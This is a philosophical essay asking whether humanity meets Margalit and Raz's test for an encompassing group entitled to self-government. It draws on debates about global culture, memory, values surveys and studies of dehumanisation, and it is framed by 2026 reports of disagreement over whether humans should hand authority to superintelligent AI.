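# Is humanity an encompassing group with a claim to self-government?

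## What is an encompassing group, and why might one be entitled to govern itself?

Self-determination is the idea that a group of people may decide for itself who governs it. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a right of nations, and Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, gave one of the standard accounts of which groups have a claim to it. They argued that self-government matters for "encompassing groups", whose culture reaches into most parts of life and whose members draw much of their sense of who they are from belonging. Is humanity as a whole such a group, and would it then have a claim to govern itself? The question had little practical importance until recently, because only humans could govern. In November 2026, however, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the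 AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he favours any such surrender. He wrote in a post that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The same month, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asked where the consent of most of humanity would enter such a plan. Amodei and Teslo both write as if humanity, or society at large, could hold a right that philosophers have usually kept for peoples, but it is far from obvious that humanity can hold it.

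### What "humanity" denotes

Whether humanity is an encompassing group with a claim to self-government may depend on what "humanity" means. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns finds that philosophers who worry about human extinction often mean different things by the word. The dictionary definition, which is roughly what most people would say if asked, is everyone now alive. Biologists mean the species *Homo sapiens*, which lasts until its last member dies. Writers on the far future tend to mean something that outlives all its present members. Toby Ord, for instance, writes of "our" future and "our" potential in a way that includes achievements centuries from now. Finneron-Burns points out that humanity in this sense would stay the same thing even if other people replaced everyone alive today.

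Some definitions of humanity are based on what humans can do. Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, means by "humanity" all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that humans create, so a sufficiently advanced AI might belong. Finneron-Burns tests such definitions with imagined cases. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but she suspects many people would say that humanity has not. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies combined with reason, culture and flourishing.

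From here on, "humanity" means everyone now alive unless stated otherwise. This is the plainest sense of the word and the best one for a question about self-government, because only living people can recognise one another as members of a group, hold a vote, or lose power to somebody else. It also avoids settling other questions by definition. If the definition included culture, humanity would already partly pass a test that is largely about culture, and if it included all intelligent life from Earth, an AI could not count as an outsider. Past and future people still matter, since the living inherit their culture from the dead and make decisions that bind the unborn.

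### The six features

Debates about nationalism usually exclude humanity from the start. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, the nationalist first asks whether one kind of large group, "smaller than the whole of mankind", has central moral importance. Margalit and Raz instead ask what good self-government does and which characteristics would let a group receive that good. They don't begin by defining a nation, because that would assume that nations are the groups entitled to self-determination. They accept that tribes or religious communities may turn out to qualify. To identify the relevant characteristics, they compare nations with groups that obviously have no right to self-determination, such as fiction readers or supporters of Tottenham, a London football club. They took for granted a world of states and many peoples, and thought it pointless to speculate about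 a world with a different basic social make-up. Applying their test to all of humanity therefore extends it beyond what they had in mind, though nothing in the wording of the characteristics forbids this.

The first feature of an encompassing group is a common character and a common culture, and most of its other features depend on that culture. The culture covers many varied and important parts of life and marks out styles of life, occupations, pursuits and kinds of relationship. We expect a nation, for example, to have a cuisine, a way of building, a language, a literature, music, dress, ceremonies and holidays. None of these is necessary, but the group's traditions must extend across many areas of life, including some that matter a great deal to people's well-being. Margalit and Raz call such a culture pervasive.

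People who grow up among the members acquire the group's culture, which shapes the careers open to them, the leisure activities they have learned to enjoy and can therefore choose, their manners with strangers and friends, what husbands and wives expect of each other, and which other ways of living they can come to like. A migrant may shed one culture and take on another, though Margalit and Raz describe the process as slow, painful and seldom complete. Some people take nothing from their surroundings except a wish to reject them. The culture also shapes people who grow up inside it without being members. If the group then refuses to accept them, they are badly off, because they have learned to want a life they cannot have. Since adults hand the culture on to children, the members share a history, but they need not live in one place.

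Membership also depends partly on mutual recognition. These groups have no formal admission procedure, and people belong partly because other members informally acknowledge them as members. This recognition is based on criteria such as birth or a common upbringing, but someone who meets all the criteria and whom the others still reject is at best a marginal or problematic member.

The importance of membership to people's idea of themselves is closely tied to recognition. Margalit and Raz are interested in memberships with a "high social profile", which are among the first facts people use to place one another and interpret one another's conduct. A person's trade has a high profile in some countries and a low one in others. Because people see themselves largely as they expect others to see them, a membership that everyone notices becomes an important part of how members explain who they are,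 why they react as they do and where their tastes come from.

Next, a person does not have to earn membership in such a group. Margalit and Raz give the example that being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not. An outsider cannot join simply by choosing to; he has to take on the group's culture, tastes and habits over a long time. Margalit and Raz think unearned membership makes these groups suitable as the basis of a person's identity, since an identity based on accomplishment is threatened whenever the accomplishment is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites them for the common view that national belonging is involuntary. Voluntarists disagree, and the classic statement of their view is Ernest Renan's 1882 description of a nation as an "everyday plebiscite".

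The last feature is anonymity. The members cannot all know each other, so they recognise each other by general characteristics, and they tend to develop quick ways of doing so, such as symbols, group ceremonies, special manners and particular words. Margalit and Raz exclude small groups because relations among people who all know one another have a markedly different character.

Humanity easily meets the conditions of unearned belonging and anonymity. People are human from birth, without effort, and nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of the other eight billion. None of the six conditions limits a group's size. The conditions of culture, growing up in that culture, recognition and self-identification are harder for humanity to meet.

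### Fiction readers and football supporters

The fiction-reading public is not an encompassing group, although it has a history that scholars study. Margalit and Raz mention its spread from women to men and from one class to others, and the change from reading aloud in small groups to reading silently. But fiction readers share no wide-ranging culture, and membership doesn't depend on mutual recognition, since a person can join just by reading fiction, whether or not anybody notices. In most societies someone can also be a typical reader without knowing it, because people do not sort their doctors, shopkeepers and acquaintances by whether they like novels. In some countries, members of the intelligentsia recognize each other by their talk about the latest novel. There the reading public gains recognition and visibility, though presumably still no culture that covers the rest of life.

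Margalit and Raz never explain why Tottenham supporters are not an encompassing group, but the reason seems to be that they lack a pervasive culture. A club does not supply a language, a range of careers or a settled idea of what spouses owe each other. The supporters are too numerous to all know each other, and they seem to meet the conditions of recognition and identity, at least in some places. Margalit and Raz note that football cultures differ in whether supporting a club is one of the main markers of a person. Where it is, supporters recognize each other by scarf and song and regard the club as part of who they are. If this reading is right, people can feel close to each other without forming an encompassing group, so surveys showing that people feel close to all other humans would not by themselves show that humanity is such a group.

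Margalit and Raz say that the features are vague, that each is a matter of degree, and that the list is meant to pick out what explains the value of self-government, not to serve as a legal definition. The features do not entail one another, but they tend to go together, since a culture that determines most of people's options is likely to become a focus of identity too. A group that had some of the features strongly and others faintly would be an awkward case, and the 1990 paper gives no rule for deciding it.

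Margalit and Raz also think that almost everyone belongs to at least one encompassing group and that many people belong to several, because some religious communities, tribes, ethnic and racial groups and even social classes meet the description. A person's loyalty to Scotland or to Islam is therefore no evidence against her also belonging to a larger group with the same features. But Margalit and Raz acknowledge that including social classes creates a problem, because classes clearly have no right to self-determination. If some classes nonetheless have all six features, then having the features only makes a group a candidate for the right, and something further must decide which candidates have it.

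### From the group to its members

For Margalit and Raz, a shared culture and a sense of belonging bear on political power because they matter to the well-being of individual people. A life goes well, they hold, when a person succeeds in worthwhile goals and relationships, and beyond biological survival, those goals come from a culture. Nobody can set out to be a concert pianist, a godmother or a defence barrister except in a society where people already have some idea, much of it tacit, of what such a person does, what others may expect of her, and what counts as doing it well. Familiarity with a culture, they argue, sets the limits of what a person can imagine doing, and taking part in it sets the limits of what she can feasibly do.

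If so, people have a stake in the state of their culture as well as in their own place in it. When a culture decays, or others persecute or discriminate against it, its members have fewer and less attractive options and are less likely to succeed in them. The last apprentice in a dying craft may be as gifted as any of her predecessors, but fewer people can teach her, buy her work or judge its quality.

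The other half of the argument concerns respect. People's sense of identity depends on the encompassing groups they belong to, and their self-respect depends on how much others respect those groups. A man who hears every day that his people are stupid or dirty suffers even if nobody is talking about him in particular. Margalit and Raz conclude that individual dignity requires that these groups be generally respected and not ridiculed, hated, discriminated against or persecuted. This part of the argument is harder to extend to humanity than the part about options, because contempt for a people usually comes from another people.

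Margalit and Raz regard all this as common sense, so they qualify it. Strangers can take part in a culture, often with only a slight handicap, and things other than group membership affect people's opportunities and self-respect. It may be a brute fact that people live in groups with pervasive cultures and care how others regard them, but the argument requires only that they do. Some groups are pernicious because their culture depends on exploiting or persecuting others or their own members, and the case for protecting those groups is weaker and may vanish.

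They also argue that a group's interests do not reduce to those of its members. A group can prosper while its members gain nothing. An American moon landing, for example, may raise the world's admiration for the United States, which is in the group's interest, without making any American better off. But the moral importance of a group's interests does depend on what they do for individuals. Other things being equal, the fortunes of a larger group therefore matter more, because they may affect more lives.

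Finneron-Burns notes that, if humanity is something over and above the people who make it up, its good can conflict with theirs. For example, drastic cuts in consumption might help the species last longer but make life much worse for people alive now. Anyone who follows Margalit and Raz would have to say which individuals benefit from the survival or glory of the species, and how, rather than treat it as automatically outweighing the good of individuals.

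### Self-government as a means

Margalit and Raz define self-government as a group's general political power over itself and its members. The group decides matters that are proper to politics and concern it, though some matters may lie outside politics, as doctrines of limited government hold. A group's prosperity matters to its members, but this alone does not show that the group should have this power. They see the link between prosperity and self-government as instrumental, meaning that self-government is good for what it brings about. Sometimes political independence helps a group flourish and keep its self-respect, and sometimes the group cannot do so without it.

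How often this happens depends on history. Campaigns for independence usually dwell on past persecution, but the instrumental case does not require it, because a minority can also suffer from a majority's ignorance, neglect or indifference, which may be so entrenched that nobody can realistically hope to change them. Nor is persecution sufficient, because there may be other ways to end it, and because independence can bring economic decline, cultural decay or disorder that leaves the members worse off. The interests of non-members count too, so evidence that independence would harm either group can always be used to rebut an instrumental argument.

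Defenders of national self-government often object that this overlooks the value self-government has in itself. Margalit and Raz consider the argument for that view that they think is most promising, which extends the value of individual self-expression to groups in four steps.

1. Membership of an encompassing group is an important part of a person's personality, and her well-being depends on giving it full expression.
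2. Expressing membership essentially includes showing it in the open, public life of the community.
3. This requires expressing it in political activity, because politics is an essential arena of community life.
4. Self-government is therefore valuable in itself, since the group needs it in order to have a political dimension.

They fully accept the opening premise. They also accept that membership needs public expression, which requires that the group enjoy public respect and that its members be able to identify with it openly and take part in its culture. But public life is wider than political life, and a person can live well without political activity, at least in normal times. (They make an exception for moral crises; Germans in the Weimar Republic had a duty to oppose Nazism politically.) Even a person who wants to fight politically for her group can do so in a state that the group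 shares with others. Members of several nations can compete in one parliament for money and recognition. The need for political expression therefore doesn't show that the boundaries of the state must match those of the group. Where prejudice or fanaticism makes a shared state unworkable, separation may be right, but the reason is again what separation achieves.

The reply is a good one against a nationalist. A Scot who wants to act politically as a Scot can do so at Westminster. It is less clear how the reply would apply to humanity, because at present all politics takes place among humans, and there is no larger polity in which humans are one community among others. If an AI took over government entirely, people would lose the political arena as well as a state with the right boundaries. Margalit and Raz think the option of political activity has intrinsic value for every adult, so they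 can object to such a handover without relying on costs and benefits. But this objection protects an individual's option to take part in politics somewhere, and it would hold whether or not humanity is an encompassing group. Other philosophers give groups a stronger non-instrumental claim. In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* (2024), for example, Maguire derives a presumption against outside interference from the intrinsic value of the relationship between members of a nation.

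On the instrumental view, a defender of human self-government has to say what people would lose without it. Amodei, as Castro reports, compared rule by AI with autocracy, and said that even if a centralised authority made decisions more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Margalit and Raz could agree, but they would need to point to some harm to people's lives. They can count harm to how people feel, because they reject the picture of an official who adds up satisfactions and knows what is good for everyone. Much of what matters is whether people feel at home or alienated, respected or humiliated, in their surroundings. A group that wrongly believes others are persecuting it can suffer many of the ills of real persecution. An independent observer may forecast future danger better than the group's members, but must still take account of how they will feel. An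 outside ruler who managed everything well but left people feeling humiliated would therefore harm them. This defence of self-government fails, though, if people would be content and better off under an outside ruler.

### The case for self-government and the right to decide on it

Margalit and Raz distinguish the case for a group's self-government from its right to decide the matter. The case for self-government concerns which arrangement is best. The right to self-determination, in their words, answers the question "who is to decide?", and it binds others even when the group decides badly. A people that votes to leave a larger state in which it would be better off makes a mistake, but it is entitled to do so. They note that one could imagine a different right, under which other states would have to grant self-government whenever the case for it was sound, but this is not the right that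 international politics recognises.

Ordinary voting cannot settle who holds the right to self-government, since people have to know who the voters are before they can count votes. Letting every part of a larger whole veto its own inclusion does not help either, because it leaves open which groups count as parts. Margalit and Raz ask whether all the people whose surnames begin with "g" and end with "e" could claim a veto. Some principle has to pick out the groups that count, and theirs is the importance of encompassing groups to the lives of their members.

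A group that decides its own future judges its own case. It may neglect its neighbours, or oppress women or minorities within it, so the right has limits, including conditions on territory and on the group's motives. Margalit and Raz still leave the decision with the group, because its members are best placed to judge whether it will suffer without political independence and because there is no better judge available. They write that an impartial international tribunal would have been "a far superior solution", but in 1990 no such body existed that could be relied on to enforce its rulings, and they saw no prospect of one in the near future.

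## Does humanity share a pervasive culture?

The pervasive culture that Margalit and Raz describe is one that the members of a group share and that people acquire by growing up among them, so humanity has one only if a single culture reaches more or less everybody. Every society that anthropologists have described has a culture, and nearly every child grows up in one, but this doesn't show that humanity shares a culture. Nearly every child learns a language too, but there is no language that every child learns. People whose surnames begin with "g" and end with "e" also all have some culture, and that doesn't give them a common one.

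The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that humanity has no shared culture. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he writes that humanity "has members but no memory", and infers that it has no history or culture. He adds that it has no festivals or familiar ways of life, because although having such things is human, there is no single human way of having them. In a 1989 lecture, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Walzer had drawn a related contrast between two kinds of universalism. "Covering-law" universalism holds that, as there is one God, there is one justice and one correct understanding of the good life for all humanity. "Reiterative" universalism holds that each people works out its own way of life, and that only this repeated process is universal. The fact that all peoples have cultures therefore does not show that humanity shares one. Walzer has a political stake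 in the question. *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review in Law & Liberty, describes his commitment to "cultural autonomy and national independence". But his point about culture would stand even if nations deserved much less power than he thinks.

### Human universals

Anyone who argues that humanity shares a culture has to say what that culture contains. The best-known list is in the anthropologist Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991), which collects traits that ethnographers had reported in every society they knew of. Brown describes an imaginary "Universal People" who have all these traits. They gossip, joke, tell stories and use metaphor. They cook, dance, make music, give gifts and mourn their dead, and they have marriage, property, etiquette and ideas of right and wrong.

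The portrait covers most of the areas of life Margalit and Raz mention, but it is too general to live by. A bride needs to know whether she will live with her husband's parents, whose family pays whom, who handles the money and whether she could leave. Knowing that people everywhere marry does not answer these questions, and someone who knew Brown's whole list would still not know how to behave at any particular wedding.

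Many universals also have the wrong origin to be evidence of a shared culture. Brown proposed three sources for them: very old and useful inventions, such as cooking with fire, that spread everywhere; physical facts that all peoples face; and the evolved human mind. Only the spread of inventions resembles the process Margalit and Raz describe, in which adults hand a culture on to children. People blind from birth smile when they are happy, which they cannot have copied from watching their elders, so smiling belongs more to human nature than to any tradition.

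Universals explain why people can learn one another's cultures at all. Walzer allows that members of different societies can acknowledge each other's ways, answer each other's cries for help and sometimes march in each other's parades. But they still have to learn each other's cultures. If humanity already had a pervasive culture, a migrant from Hanoi to Oslo would remain within it, much as someone who moves from Bergen to Oslo remains within Norwegian culture.

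### Going through the list

Some of the things Margalit and Raz expect of a nation now look much alike across the world. People in most large cities can buy jeans, instant noodles and Coca-Cola, and an office block in Nairobi resembles one in Warsaw. But people often adapt what they import to local tastes. Chillies, tomatoes and potatoes left the Americas after 1492, and cooks in Thailand, Italy and Ireland turned them into dishes that now count as typically Thai, Italian and Irish. The sociologist Jan Nederveen Pieterse has long argued that this mixing, which he calls hybridization, describes globalisation better than a clash of cultures or a convergence on one centre. In *Global Culture, 1990, 2020*, Pieterse (2020) writes that global culture exists, "but only in a thin fashion". He is reflecting on thirty years of debate and offers no data, but the food and clothing examples fit his description.

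Humanity shares less in language and ceremony. People speak about 7,000 languages. English has the most speakers, roughly 1.5 billion, but most of them learned it as a second language, and more than four out of five people don't speak it. Nearly every state uses the same calendar for official purposes, so New Year's Eve is close to a worldwide holiday, and the Olympic Games and the football World Cup are close to worldwide ceremonies. But families gather for different holidays, such as Eid, Diwali, Christmas or the Lunar New Year.

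Humanity comes closest to sharing a pervasive culture in its careers. The shared, partly tacit knowledge on which Margalit and Raz say a career depends is now international in many occupations. Pilots and air traffic controllers around the world train in a standard English phraseology. Chemists everywhere use the same periodic table, publish in the same journals and compete for the same prizes. A merchant in Chile can sell to one in Korea under a United Nations convention on sales contracts that both countries have joined. The rules of chess and football are nearly the same everywhere. A girl in Senegal who wants to become a mathematician forms that ambition within an international tradition, and mathematicians on several continents will judge whether she has succeeded. That tradition does what Margalit and Raz expect of a culture, since it determines what she can aim for and gives the aim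 its meaning.

Humanity shares much less in family life. Some countries allow a man to have several wives, while others imprison him for it. In some places parents choose their children's spouses, and in others the couple decide without consulting them. International law has produced a few common standards, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member state of the United Nations except the United States has ratified. However, many of those states entered reservations where the convention conflicted with their religious or domestic law. Few things matter more to people's well-being than what spouses, parents and children owe each other, so this is a serious gap in a culture that is supposed to be pervasive.

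What humanity shares also reaches people unequally. A surgeon in Lagos may have more in common, in work and tastes, with a surgeon in London than with a herder in northern Nigeria. The herder uses a phone and medicines that come out of world science but takes no part in it. So the international world of careers may be the culture of a professional class more than of humanity, and Margalit and Raz accept that some social classes meet their description of an encompassing group.

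One could reply that this asks for too much uniformity. India's constitution lists 22 languages, staple foods differ between Kerala and Punjab, and in most of the country Hindus, Muslims and Christians marry and inherit under different laws. If Indians nonetheless share a pervasive culture, a group can have one without sharing a language, a cuisine or marriage laws, and humanity's diversity would differ from India's only in degree. The reply has some force, because Margalit and Raz treat all the features of an encompassing group as matters of degree. But Indians also share a parliament, national examinations, Hindi cinema and cricket, and their schools teach them a common past that runs through British rule, independence and Partition. Humanity has few equivalents, and Walzer and others think the lack of a shared past is decisive.

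### Can humanity have a memory?

The British sociologist Anthony D. Smith, a leading scholar of nationalism, thought a global culture would lack memory. *Memory Unbound* (Levy and Sznaider, 2002) quotes him as writing that "a timeless global culture answers to no living needs and conjures no memories". Because he thought people's identities rest on what they remember, he saw no sign that a global identity was forming. He gave a fuller reason in *Nations and Nationalism in a Global Era* (1995), where he argued that nationalism gets its power from particular pasts, because people respond to a specific nation with its own heritage and not to an ideology alone. He thought those who expected a global culture to replace nations had gone well beyond the evidence.

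Levy and Sznaider answer that nineteenth-century critics said the same of nations, complaining that a national culture was a shallow substitute for rich local ones and that nobody would identify with anything so large and impersonal. The critics were wrong. Newspapers, schoolbooks and public holidays gave millions of people a past that hardly any of them had lived through, and electronic media might do the same on a larger scale. Groups other than nations also have collective memories, and those of the Catholic Church and Judaism are far older than most states. *We could remember it for you wholesale* (2006), a chapter on memory in world politics, describes an earlier change from imperial to national forms of collective memory and asks whether a global form could follow.

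Smith himself gives grounds for a reply. On his account, nation-builders worked on older ethnic communities that already had customs, symbols and attachments to a territory. In his lecture *The resurgence of nationalism?*, he counted memories of golden ages among the resources that let nations renew themselves. For the parallel to hold, humanity would need similar material of its own. It does have stories of common origin. In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2002) mentions Adam and Eve and our descent from apes, and remarks that evolution is much better established than most nations' myths about their ancestors. But people don't commemorate early *Homo sapiens*, and the true account of our common origin is not yet a shared memory that people care about.

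Levy and Sznaider propose a different candidate, the memory of the Holocaust, which they traced in Germany, Israel and the United States over about fifty years. At first the Holocaust was hardly treated as a separate subject. The Nuremberg charges against the Nazi leaders included the killing of 5.7 million Jews, but only three of the 226 screens in an online copy deal with it. Awareness grew from the 1960s, commemoration spread in the 1980s, and by the 1990s, they argue, the Holocaust had become a moral reference point for people with no family or national connection to it. They add that it means something different in each country, and that people identify strongly with distant events only where those events resonate locally. On their view, this cosmopolitan memory gives national memories a wider frame without replacing them.

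This shows that a memory can spread beyond the group that first held it. It doesn't show that all of humanity shares one, because Germany, Israel and the United States each have unusually direct reasons to remember the Holocaust. Margalit thinks humanity ought to remember the worst attacks on the idea of a shared humanity, and Nazi crimes are his leading example. But he also warns of biased salience, because people in rich countries remember Kosovo better than Rwanda, and atrocities in Europe then come to seem morally weightier than atrocities elsewhere. A world memory built around a European catastrophe would be open to the same objection.

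Margalit, one of the two philosophers who devised the test, writes that "humanity is not a community of memory", though he adds that it may become one someday. Among the obstacles he lists is that the institutions that would store and spread shared memories are likely to be bureaucratic and soulless. Another is that memories need to be connected. A massacre in Vietnam and a massacre in the 1948 war in Palestine mean little when they are taken out of their separate histories and put side by side. He thinks it is more promising to work through existing communities of memory and get them to face the painful parts of their own past.

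When people do think about world history, they tend to see it from their own country's point of view. *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World*, by Roediger and Jäggi, describes a survey of university students in 35 countries about events and people of the past thousand years. Near the end, the students estimated what percentage their own country had contributed to world history. The average answers for the 35 countries added up to more than 1,100 per cent, so students in different countries evidently did not share the same version of world history.

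Humanity's lack of a common memory may not rule out a common culture, though Walzer thinks it does. For Margalit and Raz, a group with a common culture shares a history, but they do not say that its members must remember it. Most English speakers don't know how their language came to be full of French words, and they speak it just as well as those who do. Similarly, the Senegalese mathematician uses numerals that came from India through the Arab world, whether or not she knows it. Humanity has much shared history in this causal sense, including trade, empire, epidemics and two world wars. Common memory matters more to whether people feel they belong together than to whether they have learned the same ways of doing things.

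### How far apart are people's values?

Surveys offer a rough measure of the distance between national cultures. Muthukrishna and colleagues' *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (2020) applies the fixation index, a statistic biologists use to estimate how much of the genetic variation in two populations lies between them, to answers from 80 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, politics and trust. The index would be zero if people in two countries gave each answer in the same proportions, and one if everybody within each country agreed and the two countries disagreed completely. The United States came out close to Canada and Australia and far from countries such as Egypt, but even the larger distances were well below the middle of the scale.

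Most disagreement about values is between people of the same country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman, in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), combined 558 studies and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lay within countries. In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz analysed data on nearly 170,000 people, drawn from students and teachers in 67 countries and representative samples from 19 European countries and 62 countries worldwide. They found more consistent support for consensus on values than for diversity. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good marker of culture, since people agreed about it within countries and differed across borders.

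Average values in different countries are nevertheless moving apart. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024) found this in surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, contrary to the old prediction that countries would converge on the values of Western democracies. Values that stress tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region grew more alike. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind calls the forecast of one homogeneous global culture "almost touchingly naïve", and the survey data support this, at least for values.

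None of these numbers directly measures a pervasive culture. A Thai and a Swede may both tell an interviewer that family is very important, yet expect quite different things of a daughter-in-law. Two neighbours in Stockholm may disagree about religion, divorce and tradition, yet share a language, a school system and Midsummer customs. Four-fifths of the variation in values lies within nations. If nations still have pervasive cultures, a common culture cannot consist in agreement about values. So neither the consensus that Fischer and Schwartz found nor the divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found settles whether humanity has a pervasive culture. The divergence is still evidence against the hope that such a culture is forming, because disagreements over tolerance and self-expression are often about sex, marriage and children, where humanity already shares least.

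### A culture made of many cultures

Perhaps humanity's culture is the whole collection of human cultures rather than a single shared one. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known defence of a life that draws on many cultures in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). He imagines someone of Irish ancestry in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, wears clothes made in Korea, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment, follows Ukrainian politics and practises Buddhist meditation. Waldron agrees that people need cultural material, since stories and practices make their options meaningful, but it does not follow that one culture has to supply all the options. Communitarians argue that people owe something to the communities that made them who they are. Waldron replies that, if so, they owe something to the worldwide civilisation on which those communities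 depend.

This directly challenges the idea that a person needs a single pervasive culture. The most influential defender of that idea is the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whose view Perry (2014) sets out in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*. Kymlicka argues that people need a "societal culture", which offers "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities", public and private, and has common institutions, memories and values. It usually occupies a territory and uses one language. Such a culture is a "context of choice" that provides options and makes them meaningful. In Kymlicka's view, the man in San Francisco still lives within his societal culture. He eats Chinese food and meditates as an American, using English, in a society that has absorbed both and made them available to him.

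Kymlicka seems right about this example. A person can sample the world's cultures from San Francisco because American schools, shops, laws and manners structure the rest of his life. Somebody without such a base would find the same variety bewildering. Kymlicka's definition also excludes humanity, since humanity has no common school system or government and no common language to run them in.

Perry, however, finds the definition unstable. If a societal culture needs its own institutions, then many of the minorities that Kymlicka wants to protect don't have one, because a stronger neighbour has denied them schools and a government. If the potential for such institutions is enough, Kymlicka cannot easily explain why religions fail to qualify. Perry argues that people typically belong to several cultural groups, each of which gives meaning to different choices. One person may take her ideas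 about marriage from Islam, her politics from France and her working life from the international profession of engineering. Margalit and Raz also allow that people belong to several encompassing groups. This leaves room for humanity to be the source of some of a person's options, but it does not show that humanity is the source of enough of them to be an encompassing group, since a group that shaped only the engineer's work would be closer to a trade than to a people.

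Some cultures are made of many cultures. People from Africa, Europe and Asia created the cultures of the Caribbean, most of them under slavery or indenture. Larsen (2018), in *Do Global Memories Exist?*, contrasts Hannah Arendt's claim that a globalised culture has lost its memories with the view of the Caribbean poets Édouard Glissant and Derek Walcott that memory matters even more in such a culture, though its function has to change. In Martinique or Saint Lucia, children grow up within the mixture, hearing one creole from their neighbours and learning one set of manners. The world's cultures have also mixed, but they have not given the world's children a common upbringing of that kind.

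A collection of cultures can therefore serve some of the functions that Margalit and Raz assign to culture. It enlarges what people can imagine, and in science, sport and many careers it also provides the shared standards that make success possible. The people who benefit have an interest in its doing well. If international mathematics declined, the girl in Senegal would lose a life she had reason to want, and her own country could not easily restore it. But she still learns from her family and town how to greet an elder, what to promise a husband and how to bury her parents, and she would have learned different customs in Lima or Seoul.

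## Do people recognise one another as fellow humans, and is being human central to who they are?

Apart from culture, the test for an encompassing group concerns how people come to belong, whether others acknowledge that they do, and how much belonging matters to them. Humanity easily meets the conditions that membership is unearned and that members can be strangers to one another. Being human is even less of an achievement than belonging to a nation, since an outsider can slowly become Irish, but nobody can become human by effort or choose to stop being human. People also don't need scarves, ceremonies or passwords to tell who belongs, because they can usually see or hear that a stranger is human. But this does not settle whether they accept the stranger as a fellow member, or whether being human is a large part of how he understands himself.

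### The human family

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Its preamble begins with the dignity and equal rights of "all members of the human family", and its first article states that people should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against, and eight abstained, including South Africa, whose government had just begun to build apartheid.

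*The slow creation of humanity* (McFarland, 2011) traces how the belief that all people form one family has grown slowly since the fifteenth century. McFarland credits much of this growth to individuals, including Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish friar who defended the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Granville Sharp, who fought slavery in the English courts, and Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The belief entered law through the ending of slavery, the idea of crimes against humanity and the growth of human rights. McFarland considers the process incomplete.

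A state can vote to recognise the human family while its citizens despise their neighbours, so a vote by governments does not establish the informal recognition that an encompassing group requires. Margalit came closer to this everyday recognition in *The Decent Society* (1996), where he calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. In a critical essay on the book, *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (1997), the sociologist Steven Lukes quotes Margalit's three meanings of humiliation: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; making them lose basic control over their lives; and rejecting them from the "Family of Man". Treating people as subhuman or rejecting them from the human family refuses them recognition as fellow humans, so Margalit in effect makes that recognition a condition of self-respect.

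He also connects it with encompassing groups, which he defines in *The Decent Society* much as he and Raz did in 1990. He thinks each group reflects a different way of being human. Officials who treat a group's way of life as beneath respect therefore also reject its members from the human family, because members express their humanity by belonging to the group.

If encompassing groups are different ways of being human, then humanity seems to be what they have in common, not another such group. Lukes notes a remark about cosmopolitans that supports this, in which Margalit concedes that some people belong to no encompassing group and compares them to eclectic artists. If humanity were an encompassing group, there could be no such people, since everybody would belong to it. But the remark is a single sentence in a book of about 300 pages, and Margalit may not have been thinking about humanity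 when he wrote it.

Lukes doubts that humiliation is a single kind of wrong. Margalit's examples range from the Nazi camps to the hazing of Israeli army recruits and a French school's ban on headscarves. A headmaster who sends a girl home because of her headscarf may insult her badly without doubting that she is human. Lukes also notes that people in strictly ranked societies treat untouchables as normal members who belong at the bottom. So evidence that people hold someone in contempt is not automatically evidence that they fail to recognise him as human.

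### The "Ascent of Man" studies

Some psychologists have tried to measure the denial of humanity directly. Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, showed people a picture of human evolution, with five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. Each person used a slider to place the average member of various groups along the picture, from 0 at the ape-like end to 100 at the modern one. The blunt instructions included the statement that some people "seem no different than lower animals".

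In their first study, the researchers analysed answers from 172 of the 201 Americans they recruited online, excluding respondents of Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern origin because the list included such groups. On average, these raters gave Americans 91.5 and scored Europeans, Japanese people and Australians within two points of that. They gave Chinese people 88.4, South Koreans 86.9, Mexican immigrants 83.7, Arabs 80.9 and Muslims 77.6. Northwestern University's *How Americans See Muslims* (2015), the researchers' summary for a general audience, covers 1,065 Americans and also reports that people dehumanised Muslims most readily.

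The raters were split, which the averages don't show. Half of the 172 rated Muslims 91 or higher, and at least a quarter gave them the full 100, but another quarter rated them 60 or lower. Other samples were similarly divided. The table gives the gap between the score people gave their own group and the score they gave another, so a gap of zero means they rated the two groups as equally evolved.

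| Raters in the studies by Kteily and colleagues | Group rated | Average gap | Median gap | Gap that a quarter of raters reached or passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Americans | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Americans just after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 | Arabs | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| 128 non-Muslim Britons, days after two Muslim converts murdered a soldier in London in 2013 | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
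| 906 non-Roma Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans | Islamic State | 37.0 | 29 | 72 |

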